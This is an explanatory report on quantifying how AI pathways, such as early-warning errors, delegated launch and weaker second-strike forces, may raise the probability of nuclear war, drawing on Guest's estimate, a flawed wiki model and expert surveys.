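# How Much AI Adds to the Probability of Nuclear War: Estimates Broken Down by Pathway

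## What does it mean to say that AI raises the chance of nuclear war by a given amount?

The only nuclear attacks in war were the US bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Several states now have nuclear weapons, and armed forces are considering artificial intelligence for tasks closely related to them. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) identifies two areas where AI might support nuclear decisions: surveillance and warning, and communications. AI could also affect the risk indirectly, by changing the balance of military power or what leaders believe in a crisis. A few analysts have tried to estimate how much AI changes the probability of nuclear war. They usually divide the question into pathways, which are causal routes by which AI could make nuclear war more or less likely.

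"AI raises the chance of nuclear war by 30%" could mean that the chance rises by 30 percentage points, for example from 10% to 40%, or that it rises by 30% of its previous value, from 10% to 13%. The figure of around 30% in Rethink Priorities' 2023 blog post *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* is of the second kind, as are the comparable numbers from surveys.

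### Baseline, relative risk and attributable fraction

The baseline probability is the chance of nuclear war over a stated period in a world where the AI pathways have no effect. The relative risk is the probability given some condition, divided by the probability used for comparison. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the baseline over 30 years is 10% and the relative risk from AI is 1.3. Then:

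- probability with AI = baseline × relative risk = 10% × 1.3 = 13%
- AI's contribution = 13% − 10% = 3 percentage points
- attributable fraction = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk = 0.3 / 1.3 = 23%

The attributable fraction comes from epidemiology. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* (Gonçalves and Suzuki, 2026) defines it as the proportion by which cases of a disease would have fallen had the harmful exposure been absent. The 30% and the 23% are easy to confuse because they describe the same 3-point increase, the first relative to the baseline and the second relative to the total.

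Nuclear war has no population of patients to count, so the fraction has to apply to a probability. In this example, 23% of the 13% probability would disappear without AI. If a nuclear war broke out, and AI had only ever added to the danger, there would be roughly a 23% chance that the war would not have happened without AI.

It is hard to judge how much danger AI adds from a relative risk alone. A relative risk of 1.3 adds 0.3 percentage points if the baseline is 1%, but 6 points if the baseline is 20%. The National Academies committee remarked that analysts generally have to start from an absolute risk to calculate relative ones.

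The yearly probability of nuclear war is hard to estimate. There was one nuclear war in the first 72 years of nuclear weapons, or about 1.4% a year, but *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) rejects that rate as a guide to the present. In 1945 only one country had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate. Later incidents may have come close to war, which would argue for a higher number, and each year's danger depends on that year's politics. The cryptographer Martin Hellman instead starts by ruling out extremes. He considers a chance of 1% per day plainly too high, since nobody would then expect to survive the year, and one in a million per year plainly too low. Moving both limits inward by factors of ten, and drawing on history, he arrives at about 1% a year, to within an order of magnitude. Any estimate of AI's contribution in percentage points carries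 that uncertainty.

### Annual and cumulative probability

A small annual chance grows into a large one over decades. If the chance is 1% every year, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 99%, and the chance of getting through 30 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or 74%. The cumulative probability is the remainder:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^t = 1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

where p is the annual probability and t the number of years. The answer falls short of 30% because the formula counts the chance of at least one war, and a 30-year stretch with two wars in it counts once. To go the other way, p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/t), so that 10% over 30 years is about 0.35% a year. Baum and colleagues use a close relative of the formula, P = 1 − exp(−λt), in which λ is the average number of wars per year. At rates this low the two hardly differ. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* reports an annual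 risk of approximately 0.092% from a survey of experts and forecasters, which looks negligible. Over a century it comes to nearly 9%.

Both formulas use a constant yearly chance, which is a convenient way to put figures on one scale. The actual chance rises in a crisis and falls afterwards, and AI's effect on it would presumably change as the technology does.

The result also depends, usually only slightly, on whether the multiplier applies to the yearly rate or to the cumulative probability. A 10% baseline over 30 years becomes 13% if the cumulative probability is multiplied by 1.3, and 12.8% if each year's rate is. For a hypothetical baseline of 60%, the results are 78% and 70%, so anyone who starts from a high baseline needs to specify which one is being multiplied.

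### Kinds of nuclear use, and the five pathways

Analysts classify the ways a nuclear weapon might go off by what the attacker knows and intends. In deliberate use, a state decides to attack based on accurate information. In inadvertent use, a state wrongly concludes that it is already under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. A war that begins this way is an inadvertent nuclear war. In accidental use, safeguards or procedures fail and a weapon explodes without any direction from leaders. Baum and colleagues count only an attack by one state on another as nuclear war, so they leave an accidental explosion out of their total unless it sets off such an attack.

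Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Deterrence depends heavily on it, because an attacker gains little if the victim can still destroy the attacker's cities. Submarines and mobile launchers provide it because they can be hidden. A state that relies on missiles in fixed silos, which cannot be hidden, has a strong incentive to adopt launch on warning, the policy of firing when warned of incoming missiles, before they land. Under that policy, a false alarm can start a war. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people and systems that detect attacks and carry launch orders.

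The five pathways are these:

- Early-warning errors. Software that interprets sensor data reports an attack that is not happening, or operators accept its output without enough checking (a tendency known as automation bias), and a leader answers an attack that never came.
- Automated command. A state hands part of the launch decision to a machine, which fires in a situation that its designers did not foresee. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that this fear has crowded out more realistic ones.
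- Weaker second-strike forces. AI helps an adversary to find hidden submarines and launchers, or to disable weapons by cyberattack, and a state that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them first. Leaders only need to believe that their forces are vulnerable for this to work.
- False information in a crisis. Fabricated recordings, influence campaigns or hacked warning systems persuade leaders that a nuclear war has begun or that they ought to launch.
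- Preventive war over a lead in AI. A state attacks now to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. According to the essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, the automation of research would speed up military technology so much that some of the conditions behind the present peace would dissolve.

The first pathway leads to inadvertent war and the last to deliberate war. The others could lead to either. For example, a state that fears for its second-strike forces may deliberately strike first, but it may also adopt launch on warning, which makes inadvertent war more likely. Some pathways might also lower the probability of war. Better software might help identify false alarms, and the National Academies committee thought that AI might usefully challenge human judgment in war games meant to improve crisis management.

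### Three ways of building an estimate

The quickest method is to estimate AI's total effect and divide it among the pathways. For example, an analyst might decide that AI adds 3 percentage points to a 10% baseline, then assign half of that to early-warning errors, 30% to false information and 20% to weaker second-strike forces, which gives 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 points. (The shares are invented.) Rethink Priorities' estimate has this form. The parts always add up to the total, but any mistake in the total carries over into every pathway, and nothing in the procedure would reveal it.

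Another method starts at the bottom, with a separate estimate for each pathway, and adds them. Baum and colleagues supply a framework for the addition, though they decline to fill in the numbers because too much of the exercise would be guesswork. Their total rate of nuclear war has two branches:

λ(war) = λ(threat) × P(first strike given threat) + λ(false belief) × P(launch given false belief)

The first branch covers wars that a state starts knowingly, under some threat short of nuclear attack, and the second covers inadvertent wars. Suppose for illustration that the branches contribute 0.25% and 0.10% a year, and that AI raises the second by 50%. The total then rises from 0.35% to 0.40%, a relative risk of about 1.14, because the first branch is unchanged. AI could therefore greatly increase the danger from false alarms while raising the total only modestly. The increase in the total depends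 as much on the branch's baseline size as on AI's proportional effect on it.

Unlike percentage points, attributable fractions cannot be added exactly. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, a paper on occupational disease, gives an example with two hazards in which no worker faces both. The hazards' separate fractions are 16.7% and 37.5%, which sum to 54.2%, but the fraction for the two together is only about 44%. The sum is too high because each separate calculation leaves the other hazard's cases out of its total and so divides by too small a number.

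The remaining method multiplies a chain of conditional probabilities, each one the chance of a step given that the previous steps have happened. Baum and colleagues illustrate it with Hellman's 2008 model of a war between the United States and Russia that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962:

annual rate = λ(initiating event) × P(crisis) × P(nuclear use) × P(full-scale war)

Hellman estimated the first two terms from the historical record, at 0.06 a year and 0.33. The last two have no such record, so he let each range from 0.1 to 0.5. The product is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, and this 25-fold range comes entirely from the last two terms. AI would affect such a model by changing a particular term. If it raised the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use from 0.2 to 0.26, the product would rise by 30%.

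Modellers can also join chains into larger diagrams. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the smaller failures that must combine to cause it, each with a probability. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as an alarm, and works forward through everything that might follow. In both, the steps depend on one another. High tension between two states makes false alarms more frequent and leaders more likely to believe them, so multiplying peacetime probabilities will give too low a result.

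### Outcome, period and the world without AI

Two estimates may look contradictory when they answer different questions. Williams and colleagues' predecessors in surveying nuclear experts are a good illustration. In their own survey of 2024, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked about incidents that kill more than 10 million people within five years, but they also collected the older surveys and put the answers on an annual scale:

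| Outcome | Who answered | Median probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.68% |
| A nuclear attack within ten years | 79 non-proliferation and security experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least 10% by 2050 | 12 experts, 2022 | 3.4% | 0.12% |

Converting the estimates to a yearly basis removes the difference in period. The remaining 18-fold gap between the last two rows reflects who made the estimates, when they made them and, above all, which event they were estimating. In Hellman's chain, an analyst who counts any nuclear use drops the last term, which makes the result two to ten times larger. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) separates nuclear use from subsequent escalation for the same reason. The choice of event can change the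 ranking of the pathways as well as the total, because a pathway that tends to produce a single detonation adds much to the probability of any nuclear use but little to the probability of a wider nuclear war.

The imagined world without AI is harder to define. An attributable fraction compares what happens with a reference state, and *Attributable risk from distributed lag models* notes that this state "never occurred", so the analyst has to describe it. It might be a world with no AI, or one where AI stays as it is today. Rethink Priorities compares with a world in which none of its listed pathways has any effect, and assumes that no transformative AI arrives. That assumption removes much of the reason for a preventive war over AI, a risk another analyst might well include. The listed pathways are also all harmful. If harmful pathways multiply the risk by 1.3 and helpful ones by 0.9, the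 net figure is 1.17, and either 1.3 or 1.17 is a legitimate answer to "how much does AI add?"

Surveyed experts who forecast nuclear war presumably have AI in mind already. If they say 13%, and that figure includes a relative risk of 1.3 from AI, the baseline without AI is 13% / 1.3 = 10%. Treating the 13% as the baseline and multiplying by 1.3 again counts AI twice and gives 16.9%.

Finally, a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely an outcome is if some other event does or does not happen, may not measure that event's effect on the outcome. Williams and colleagues warn about this, using arms control as an example. A forecaster who learns that two rivals will sign a treaty may lower the estimate of nuclear war because the treaty limits weapons, or merely because signing it shows that relations have improved. Similarly, news that a state had automated part of its launch procedure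 might raise a forecast because the system could fail, and also because building it suggests that the government was badly frightened.

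## What do the published estimates that divide AI's effect among pathways say?

Only one named analyst, Oliver Guest, an associate researcher at Rethink Priorities, appears to have divided AI's effect on nuclear war among pathways and put a number on each. His estimates are in the 2023 blog post behind the 30% figure discussed above. He based the post mostly on reading he did in February and March 2022. He wrote down the basic ideas that August and edited them quickly in May 2023, without engaging with the newest work. He wanted to suggest research projects to others, and he included the numbers to give readers a sense of his views.

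### Guest's split

The 30% covers the next 30 years and concerns narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks). Guest assumes that nobody develops transformative AI (systems capable enough to change society profoundly) and divides the increase very roughly among four pathways.

| Pathway | Share of the increase | Increase relative to baseline | Points added to an assumed 10% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
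| Weaker second-strike forces | 45% | 13.5% | 1.35 |
| Delegated launch authority | 30% | 9% | 0.90 |
| Degraded information | 20% | 6% | 0.60 |
| Autonomous weapons | 5% | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Total | 100% | 30% | 3.00 |

Only the total and the shares come from Guest. The third column is each share multiplied by 30%, so weaker second-strike forces make nuclear war 0.45 × 30% = 13.5% more likely than in the comparison world. The last column applies these increases to an illustrative baseline of 10% over 30 years, since Guest does not state one.

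On the assumed baseline, the total probability of nuclear war is 13%, and weaker second-strike forces account for 1.35 points of it. If a nuclear war broke out, the chance that it was due to weaker second-strike forces would therefore be about 10%, not 45%.

Guest's estimate assumes that nobody builds transformative AI for thirty years. Someone who expects it by the 2040s can apply the figure only to futures in which that expectation is wrong, and needs a separate estimate for the others.

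In a footnote, Guest explains that the numbers are his subjective views, not the product of formal modelling, and that more rigorous research might change them significantly. He also warns that he wrote the post quickly and that it falls short of his organisation's usual standards of checking. The shares add up to 100%, but readers cannot trace any of them back to evidence. He gives no ranges either, so readers cannot tell how confident he is that second-strike forces matter more than delegated launch.

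### His doubts about each pathway

Weaker second-strike forces account for the largest share of AI's estimated effect, although Guest doubts much of the mechanism. The argument depends on deterrence being a large part of why states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, and scholars still dispute how much credit belongs to norms, ethics or national identity. If norms are the main reason, a state whose missiles become vulnerable is in less danger than the argument implies. The argument also depends on AI making nuclear weapons significantly easier to disable or destroy, or at least making leaders believe that it does.

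Guest considers two ways this might happen. The first is hacking. Some nuclear systems use so little technology that there is not much to hack. British submarine captains, for example, carry letters that tell them what to do after a nuclear strike on the UK. Governments could also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, which would lower the risk. The second is using drones and image recognition to find submarines and mobile launchers. The objection he finds most convincing is that missiles in silos do not depend on hiding, so a state whose hidden forces became visible would still have some protection, though he adds that relying more on silos would push states towards launch on warning. An attacker also has to destroy the weapons it finds, perhaps all of them at once, or face retaliation from the survivors. The United States could supposedly follow Russian submarines from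 their bases for much of the Cold War, and no nuclear strike resulted.

Elsewhere in the notes he tentatively claims that these mechanisms are unlikely to undermine deterrence, so the 45% seems to come largely from the chance that leaders will act on mistaken beliefs. This is coherent, since belief alone can prompt a first strike. But it makes the largest number in the estimate depend on what leaders will believe in a crisis, which is at least as hard to forecast as what the technology will do.

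Delegated launch raises a different difficulty, because it covers several arrangements that are not equally plausible. In the most extreme, a state puts its whole nuclear command system under AI control to guarantee retaliation even if an attack kills its leaders. Guest gives several reasons to doubt that this will happen. Other states could hardly verify the arrangement, so a government could get the same deterrent effect by bluffing. The usual precedent, the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, was less automatic than people often suppose. According to the book Guest considers the most reliable source, soldiers in a bunker decided whether to launch based on sensor data. Because these soldiers would survive a first strike, Soviet leaders had less need to react hastily to an uncertain warning, which made the system in that respect a safety measure. Guest also read notes from workshops on AI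 and nuclear weapons at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), where senior officials seemed to regard full automation as crazy. He considers this weak evidence because the notes do not identify the speakers and officials may have had reasons to lie.

He is more open to milder versions. People might keep formal authority over a launch but defer to software that reports an attack. A submarine or bomber without a crew might be able to fire its own weapons if a war seemed to have started, although he calls it very speculative to argue that Russia's Poseidon or the American Raider bomber is such a system. A single 30% covers all of these versions, so a reader who finds full automation implausible but worries about over-trusted software cannot separate the two.

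Degraded information is the only pathway for which Guest lists no reasons for doubt. It includes hacking of early-warning systems. A third state or a terrorist group could provoke a war between two other states by making a false attack appear on a nuclear power's screens. Leaders who suspect hacking might also stop trusting an empty screen and act on the fear of an attack they cannot see. The pathway also includes deepfakes and influence campaigns aimed at decision-makers, though Guest leaves open whether leaders would rely on sources that such material could reach. He does not explain why this pathway gets a smaller share than delegated launch, whose most prominent version he finds hard to believe.

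He only briefly discusses autonomous weapons, which carry conventional arms and choose their targets without an operator. Weapons from two armies might react to one another so fast that the exchange reaches nuclear systems before anyone can stop it, or a malfunction might kill so many civilians that a government retaliates with nuclear weapons. He counters that nuclear powers have used violence against one another without resorting to nuclear weapons, and that autonomous weapons are most useful where communications are poor, which would slow any escalation. Neither objection bears much on his remaining scenario, in which autonomous weapons shift the conventional balance and a state that can no longer defend itself with conventional weapons becomes more willing to use nuclear ones.

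### What the four pathways leave out

Guest acknowledges in his first note that he left out the ways AI might lower the risk. He mentions an article arguing that AI could strengthen nuclear stability. He did not find it very convincing, but thought it might show what decision-makers believe because NATO's director for nuclear policy co-wrote it. A fuller account would include both the ways AI could lower the risk and the ways it could raise it, as in early warning. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), software that recognises patterns faster than people could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, but it could also report an attack that is not happening.

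Preventive war over a lead in AI is missing too. The assumption that transformative AI does not arrive only partly explains this omission, because governments can go to war over a technology they merely expect. A state might strike a rival's data centres because it wrongly believed transformative AI was a year away. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of task), counts preventive war separately from at least three other ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence.

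Guest's scheme has no separate pathway for early-warning errors. Excessive trust in a faulty warning system falls under delegated launch, and hacked warning systems fall under degraded information. His figures therefore imply only a range for these errors, from almost none of the increase to, at most, all of both pathways. Together those pathways add 15% (9% + 6%) relative to the baseline, or 1.5 percentage points if the baseline is 10%.

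Leaving out pathways also changes the shares of those that remain. Suppose that a preventive war over AI would add 5% to the baseline, an invented figure. The total increase would go from 30% to 35%, and the share due to weaker second-strike forces would fall from 45% to 39%, even though they would still add 13.5% to the baseline. It is therefore better to compare Guest's estimate with a future one by using increases relative to the baseline, provided that both analysts state their totals.

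### The Longterm Wiki model

Another set of numbers comes from the "Autonomous Weapons Escalation Model" on Longterm Wiki, a website about long-term risks with an emphasis on AI. Its founder has described the site as something between an official wiki and a personal project. Language models write all of it, mostly through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The founder has said that some of the site's models are better than others and has warned that any percentage without a citation may well be Claude's guess. The escalation model is worth examining because it uses a chain of conditional probabilities, as a serious estimate would, and because its numbers contradict one another.

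The chain has four steps:

0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.195

One incident involving autonomous weapons thus has a 19.5% chance of escalating through every step. If there are 25 independent incidents in a year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.195)^25 ≈ 99.6%

The model's table gives 4.2%. The multiplication in the chain is correct, so the mistake lies somewhere between the single incident and the year.

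The annual probability would still be well above 4.2% without the assumption that incidents are independent, which may be wrong because incidents in the same year share the same political climate. Even if the 25 incidents were so closely linked that either all of them escalated or none did, the annual probability would be 19.5%, because the chance that at least one incident escalates can't be smaller than the chance that a particular one does. For 25 independent incidents to give 4.2%, the chance per incident would have to be about 0.17%, less than a hundredth of the 19.5% that the chain gives. Alternatively, the chance per incident could stay at 19.5% if an incident happened only about once in five years.

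It is also unclear which number to keep. If 19.5% were right, a year with 25 incidents would almost certainly end in disaster, which is hard to reconcile with the past clashes between nuclear powers that did not escalate further. But 4.2% a year is also very high, amounting to about 72% over 30 years. If the last step of the chain is nuclear use, 4.2% is nearly twice the highest annual rate in the expert surveys described above, even though it covers only autonomous weapons. The four inputs have no evidence behind them, so correcting the arithmetic would only make the guess consistent, and the model cannot serve as a check on Guest's estimate.

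### Lists without probabilities

Most writing on AI and nuclear risk lists pathways without estimating how much each one contributes. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) has one of the fuller lists, with six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely, but it assigns no probability to any of them. Four of the six correspond roughly to parts of Guest's scheme.

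| Route in Maas and colleagues | Nearest place in Guest's split |
|---|---|
| AI authorises launches or draws up target lists | Delegated launch (30%) |
| AI speeds up conflict and leaves people less time to decide | None of its own |
| AI fails in supporting systems, such as power grids or intelligence computers | None |
| AI distorts the information that leaders receive | Degraded information (20%) |
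| AI helps attackers hack nuclear command systems | Divided between second-strike forces (45%) and degraded information (20%) |
| AI upsets the wider strategic balance, for instance by helping to track submarines | Second-strike forces (45%), with some overlap with autonomous weapons (5%) |

Analysts draw the boundaries between pathways differently. Guest puts cyberattacks that disable weapons in one pathway and those that fake an attack in another. Maas and colleagues group the two together and add a danger that fits neither of his categories. Because many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a state might mistake a cyberattack on its conventional forces for an attempt to cripple its nuclear command. They also leave open whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.

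Shorter decision times are the most substantial item on their list that Guest's lacks. Even if no one has deployed AI in nuclear command, a government that believes its rival's AI lets it act faster may feel pressure to decide before it has understood the situation. SIPRI (2025) raises the same concern about decision-support software, which could push officials to react faster and so make miscalculation more likely. Guest's 30% for delegated launch might include some of this risk, but he does not mention it.

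Maas and colleagues agree with Guest that governments show little interest in automated launch. Senior American defence officials have promised to keep a person involved in nuclear decisions, and Chinese military AI programmes do not seem to focus on automated launch. It is also technically difficult, because training software to recognise nuclear targets such as mobile launchers takes many reliable images, which are hard to collect. Maas and colleagues still keep the pathway on their list, because such a system, if built, could fail as other complicated systems in nuclear forces have.

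They also classify how a war might start, adding catalytic escalation to the usual categories of deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use. In catalytic escalation, a third party tricks two nuclear states into fighting each other, for example by interfering with one state's warning systems. A single route can lead to several kinds of escalation. Drones that loiter near a rival's nuclear forces might give their owner a real chance of a successful first strike, which could tempt it to attack deliberately, or they might send back faulty information and cause an inadvertent war. Six routes and four kinds of escalation make 24 combinations, and a complete numerical version would need a probability for each one that is not negligible.

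Maas and colleagues do make a quantitative argument about autonomous weapons, but on a different question from Guest's 5%. They ask whether swarms of armed drones could themselves cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They start from another analyst's figure of $100 for a small lethal drone. If half the drones succeed and delivery doubles the cost, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and about $40 million. Estimates put an American B61 nuclear bomb at $4.9 million and a Minuteman III missile, without its warheads, at $33.5 million. Swarms therefore look somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction.

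Production is a more serious obstacle. In 2019 the defence publisher Jane's forecast that more than 80,000 surveillance drones but only 2,000 attack drones would be bought worldwide over the following decade. The chapter concludes that swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, though this could change if states took over the factories that supply the civilian market, where around 5 million drones were sold in 2020. These findings don't bear on whether an incident with a few autonomous weapons could lead to nuclear war, so the chapter doesn't support Guest's low share for that pathway.

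Other reports divide the subject differently. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) organises its assessment by type of military system, with headings for nuclear command, the credibility of second-strike forces, and non-nuclear weapons that use AI, but none for deepfakes. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written to advise philanthropic donors, stresses faster decisions, automation bias, accidents in complex systems and military competition over AI. It calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier", but its summary gives no value for the multiplier. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that an AI arms race that turned military would raise the probability of a nuclear first strike, but does not say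 by how much.

The numbers are lacking partly because there is little data. Maas and colleagues note that nobody has observed an all-out nuclear war, so analysts have to combine records of near misses with expert judgement and accept extreme uncertainty. Secrecy is another likely reason. Guest asked readers to be careful about publishing ways to hack nuclear weapons or find hidden ones. He thought even mistaken research could do harm by persuading leaders that their forces are vulnerable. The people best placed to estimate the risk from weaker second-strike forces, the pathway he ranks highest, therefore have a good reason not to publish their estimates.

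### Numerical models of related questions

No estimate from 2025 or 2026 appears to divide AI's effect on nuclear war among pathways and put a number on each. But researchers have built quantitative models of related problems in that time, and these give some idea of what such an estimate would involve.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the closest study in method, covers cybercrime and other cyberattacks. It represents each attack scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node's probability depends on the nodes leading into it. A computer draws random values through the network many times to produce a spread of outcomes. Unlike Guest's split, this method carries a change in one step through to all the steps that depend on it. In a nuclear version, a node for political tension might affect both the rate of alarms and the chance that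 leaders believe them. The structure would transfer easily, but the probabilities would be harder to adapt because there is no record of launches on false alarms comparable to the record of cyberattacks, which happen often enough for analysts to check at least some of their numbers against experience.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how wars outside the great powers could increase the risks from AI, rather than how AI could increase the risk of war. The paper breaks each causal story into factors that multiply together, much as Hellman did for nuclear war. It then judges how likely each factor is to change, using the yardstick by which British intelligence analysts translate words such as "likely" into numerical ranges. The paper notes that these probabilities express confidence in the direction of a change, not its size, so a factor could be rated very likely to rise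 with no indication of whether it would rise by 1% or double. Likewise, a judgment that AI-assisted submarine tracking is "very likely" to raise the danger of war does not provide a figure for Guest's third column.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, simulates how AI might affect the spread of nuclear weapons. In the simulation, technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme compete with technologies that help others detect it. The reported results stay stable when the initial gap between the two changes by 20% in either direction. Guest's estimate has no such test, because it has no parameters to vary. The simulation does not model war, but it suggests a pathway missing from his list. If AI made secret programmes easier to hide, more states might acquire nuclear weapons, and there would be more pairs of rivals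 who could use them.

PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026), which looks ahead to 2030, gives a baseline probability of 1.3% for nuclear war between the two countries across all the escalation pathways it considers. When the United States deploys nuclear weapons forward, the estimated likelihood of nuclear use rises from 1.1% to 3.4%, a relative risk of about 3.1. That is far larger than the relative risk of 1.3 that Guest assigns to all his AI pathways together. But it is a conditional forecast, and some of the threefold difference probably reflects the fear of war that would lead a government to move its weapons closer to a rival, rather than the deployment itself.

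## What do surveys of nuclear experts imply about each pathway?

In October 2024, Williams and colleagues published what was then the largest survey of nuclear experts' views on the risk of nuclear war. They asked about events that resemble some of the pathways, such as a launch on a false alarm or a loss of confidence in missile submarines, and about one policy on AI in nuclear command, but not about how much AI adds to the risk. The answers show roughly how much of the total risk respondents attached to each of these, which provides a check on Guest's split that does not depend on one person's judgement.

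### The two surveys and their baselines

The Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network recruited 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The first survey ran from March to May 2024 and covered the probability of a catastrophe and the events that might change it. The second ran from June to August and covered policies. All but three people completed both. The median respondent spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

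The study's main question was how likely a nuclear catastrophe is by 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert answered 5%, and the middle half of expert answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%. The median superforecaster answered 1%, and the middle half ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%. The median answer among 401 members of the public was 10%. Spread evenly over about 21 years, the experts' median comes to 0.24% a year and the superforecasters' to 0.05%.

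Nobody can yet check which group is closer to the truth, and an indirect test by Williams and colleagues did not settle the fivefold gap between them. They asked respondents to predict the median expert's answer, because some earlier research suggests that people who do this well also forecast real events well. The third of experts who predicted it worst gave a median 25% probability of catastrophe, against 2% for the best third, which might be a reason to discount the highest forecasts. But the middle third gave 0.5%, lower than the best third, and experts who were good at predicting their colleagues' views on shorter-term events tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe.

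### From a conditional forecast to a share of the risk

For each event, respondents gave the probability that it would happen before 2030. They also gave two conditional forecasts of a catastrophe by 2045, one supposing that the event happened and one supposing that it did not. A respondent's overall forecast is an average of these two, weighted by the probability of the event:

B = p × (R × B) + (1 − p) × N

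Here B is the overall forecast of catastrophe, p is the probability of the event, R is the relative risk if the event happens, and N is the forecast if it does not. Solving for N gives

N = B × (1 − pR) / (1 − p)

The share of the risk that the event carries is the proportion by which the forecast would fall if the respondent learned that the event was not going to happen:

share = (B − N) / B = p(R − 1) / (1 − p)

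This formula differs from the earlier one for the attributable fraction because R is measured here against the overall forecast, which already includes the chance of the event. The share also equals the odds of the event, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the extra risk, R − 1. A likely event can therefore have a large share even if it raises the risk only modestly.

The median expert gives an inadvertent detonation before 2030 a probability of 1.3% and expects it to triple the risk of catastrophe. Its share, meaning the proportion by which ruling it out would lower the forecast, is 0.013 × 2 / 0.987, or about 2.6%. A 5% forecast would rise to 15% if the detonation happened and fall to about 4.87% if it were ruled out. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, with an estimated probability of 25% and a relative risk of 2.3, has a share of 0.25 × 1.3 / 0.75, or about 43%. Ruling it out would lower the forecast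 from 5% to about 2.8%.

The table applies the formula to the medians for both groups. The probabilities and relative risks come from Williams and colleagues, and the shares are calculated from them. "Fighting" means more than 500 deaths in one calendar year.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: probability, relative risk | Share | Superforecasters: probability, relative risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
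| Deliberate detonation | 1.0%, 4 | 3.0% | 0.5%, 6.7 | 2.9% |
| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3%, 3 | 2.6% | 0.1%, 3 | 0.2% |
| Accidental detonation | 1.0%, 1 | 0 | 0.05%, 1 | 0 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25%, 2.3 | 43% | 19%, 1.9 | 21% |
| Fighting between Russia and a NATO country other than the US | 10%, 3 | 22% | 5.5%, 1.9 | 5.2% |
| Fighting between Russia and the US | 5%, 3.1 | 11% | 1.8%, 2.8 | 3.3% |
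| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25%, 1.5 | 17% | 30%, 1.2 | 8.6% |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20%, 1.4 | 10% | 6.5%, 1 | 0 |
| Non-state actor acquires nuclear weapons | 1%, 2 | 1.0% | 0.3%, 1.8 | 0.2% |

The experts' five largest shares add up to 103%. Even one consistent forecaster's shares can total more than 100%, because the events overlap. If a catastrophe tends to follow when two of the events occur together, ruling out either one would remove the same risk, so both shares would include it. Each share is the portion of the risk that depends on one event, and these portions can overlap, so they can't be treated as separate parts of the total.

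The medians also come from different people. Each respondent's answers must satisfy pR ≤ 1, since otherwise N would be negative. But a quarter of the experts put the probability of an inadvertent detonation at 10% or more, and a quarter of those with usable answers put the relative risk at 18.5 or more. Combining the two quartiles would give pR = 1.85, which is impossible, so the experts who gave the highest probabilities cannot all have given the highest relative risks. Only respondents with low baselines can give very high relative risks, since the maximum is 20 for a baseline of 5% and 5 for a baseline of 20%. The proper method is to calculate each respondent's share and then take the median of those shares, so the figures in the table are rougher estimates.

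### A check on the Taiwan figure

Respondents also divided the risk of catastrophe among rivalries, according to which would probably be the main cause. Williams and colleagues report averages of 26% for Russia and NATO, 20% for the Korean Peninsula, 19% for India and Pakistan, 14% for Israel and Iran, 13% for China and the United States, and 8% for other causes.

The 13% is hard to reconcile with the 43% for Taiwan. Even if every catastrophe between China and the United States began with an invasion of Taiwan before 2030, ruling out the invasion would remove only 13% of the risk by that route, and the other 30 percentage points would have to come from elsewhere. The relative risk for Taiwan is based on answers from only 36 experts, who had either chosen the China–US rivalry or been assigned it at random, so they might have been unusually worried about it. But that would explain little of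 the gap, because the 12 experts who chose the rivalry gave it a median of 15%, against 10% for the others.

Part of the difference could come from wars that spread. For example, an invasion of Taiwan might draw American forces away from Korea and make a war there more likely. Some of it may also reflect what an invasion would reveal about the state of the world, as with the arms control treaty in the earlier example. Many respondents may also not have compared their two answers. In any case, 43% is too high for the share of catastrophes that an invasion would cause, and the other large shares in the table may also be too high.

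### The questions closest to the AI pathways

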